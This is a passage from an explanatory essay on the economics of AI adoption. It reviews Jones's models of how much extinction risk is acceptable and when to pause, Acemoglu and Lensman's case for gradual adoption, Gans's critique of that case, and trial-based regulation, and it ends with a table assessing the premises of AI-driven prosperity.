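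Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI only increases consumption, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk, towards zero in the extreme case, because extinction would destroy so much. If AI also halves death rates, the added weight raises the acceptable risk above 90%, even with θ at 3. This last result seems a good reason to distrust the model's treatment of the far future, since it comes from adding up the longer lives of all future people and finding that they outweigh an almost certain end to humanity.

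Nobody can measure θ for people fifty times as rich as today's Americans. The happiness data resemble θ = 1, since each doubling of income adds about the same amount of happiness. Jones prefers higher values, partly because he finds it unappealing that, at θ = 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption.

The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. With θ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption, and should accept the 2% annual risk of extinction that the average American should refuse. But this assumes that the poorer person's income would also grow by 10% a year. Workers whose wages collapse would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else, with no income gain to compensate.

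The most serious objection, which Jones acknowledges, is that people can also wait until AI is safer. His second model can be extended to include this choice. Suppose θ = 2 and AI would bring 10% growth and halve deaths, but carries a 10% risk of extinction if people use it now. Using it now is better than never using it, but a one-year delay is better still if it lowers the risk to below 9.5%, and a ten-year delay is better if it lowers the risk to below about 5%. The choice then depends mostly on how much researchers could reduce the risk in the extra time, which the model does not estimate. Another extension of Jones's work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, also considers pauses and, after a programming error was corrected in 2025, favoured one for some settings.

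In a 2025 follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones also argued that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce this risk could be justified even if the welfare of future generations is ignored. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

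### The case for gradual adoption

AI could also do harm short of extinction, and most technologies spread through an economy over many years. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a technology should spread when it may turn out to be harmful and some industries couldn't stop using it. They mention schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

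In one example, there is a 20% chance that AI will eventually cause a disaster. The disaster would happen after 20 years on average, cause damage worth one to five times the output of each industry that uses AI, and leave half of those industries unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. After 20 such years, the probability falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. The least dangerous industries should therefore adopt AI first, and the others should wait.

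In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if AI raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when AI raises growth more, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because the benefits lost by waiting a few years are small compared with those that come later if all goes well. Companies would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. For instance, a social network might profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by industry, or a temporary ban on AI in the most dangerous industries.

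The model's surprising result about growth applies only when the damage from AI is larger than the benefits. Among industries where the damage is smaller, faster growth means that more should adopt AI early. The model also can't handle explosive growth, because it discounts the future at 4% and works only if growth stays below that rate. As growth approaches 4%, the recommended adoption falls to zero. That result comes more from the mathematics than from anything about AI, and the 60-year figure should not be taken as advice.

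The main objection is to the model's assumption that people learn about AI's harms just by waiting, whether or not anyone uses AI. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if people learn mostly from real use, faster adoption is generally better, especially when they can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

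Gans is probably right about harms that societies can survive and correct. For example, keeping chatbots out of every school would have taught people little about their effects there. His argument fails for extinction, since nobody would be left to use what was learned, and it is weak for harms that are hard to undo, such as a permanent loss of political power. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which a regulator decides whether a new system can go straight to the public or must first go through a limited trial. A trial provides evidence from use while exposing few people, though it can miss harms that appear only when millions use a system.

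In both Jones's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's, a single planner chooses for everyone. In practice, a country that slows down may lose ground to one that doesn't, and the world may still bear most of the risk. This is a good argument against one country slowing down alone and a reason to seek an international agreement, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

### How well the premises of prosperity hold up

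| Premise | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that could cheaply do most work would greatly raise average income | Supported | Standard growth theory, if such machines exist |
| Cheap expert help benefits people more than output figures show | Supported | People being able to get it and use it well |
| AI will speed up medical progress | Supported in direction, conditional in size | How far AI can shorten experiments and trials |
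| Wages will rise | Conditional | Some tasks staying human, and investment keeping pace with automation |
| Most people will be richer even if wages collapse | Conditional | Wide ownership of machines, or taxes and transfers |
| Governments will keep sharing the proceeds when they no longer need people's work | Open | Whether political rights survive without economic bargaining power |
| The gains justify going as fast as possible | Open | The size of the risk, and how much a delay would reduce it |
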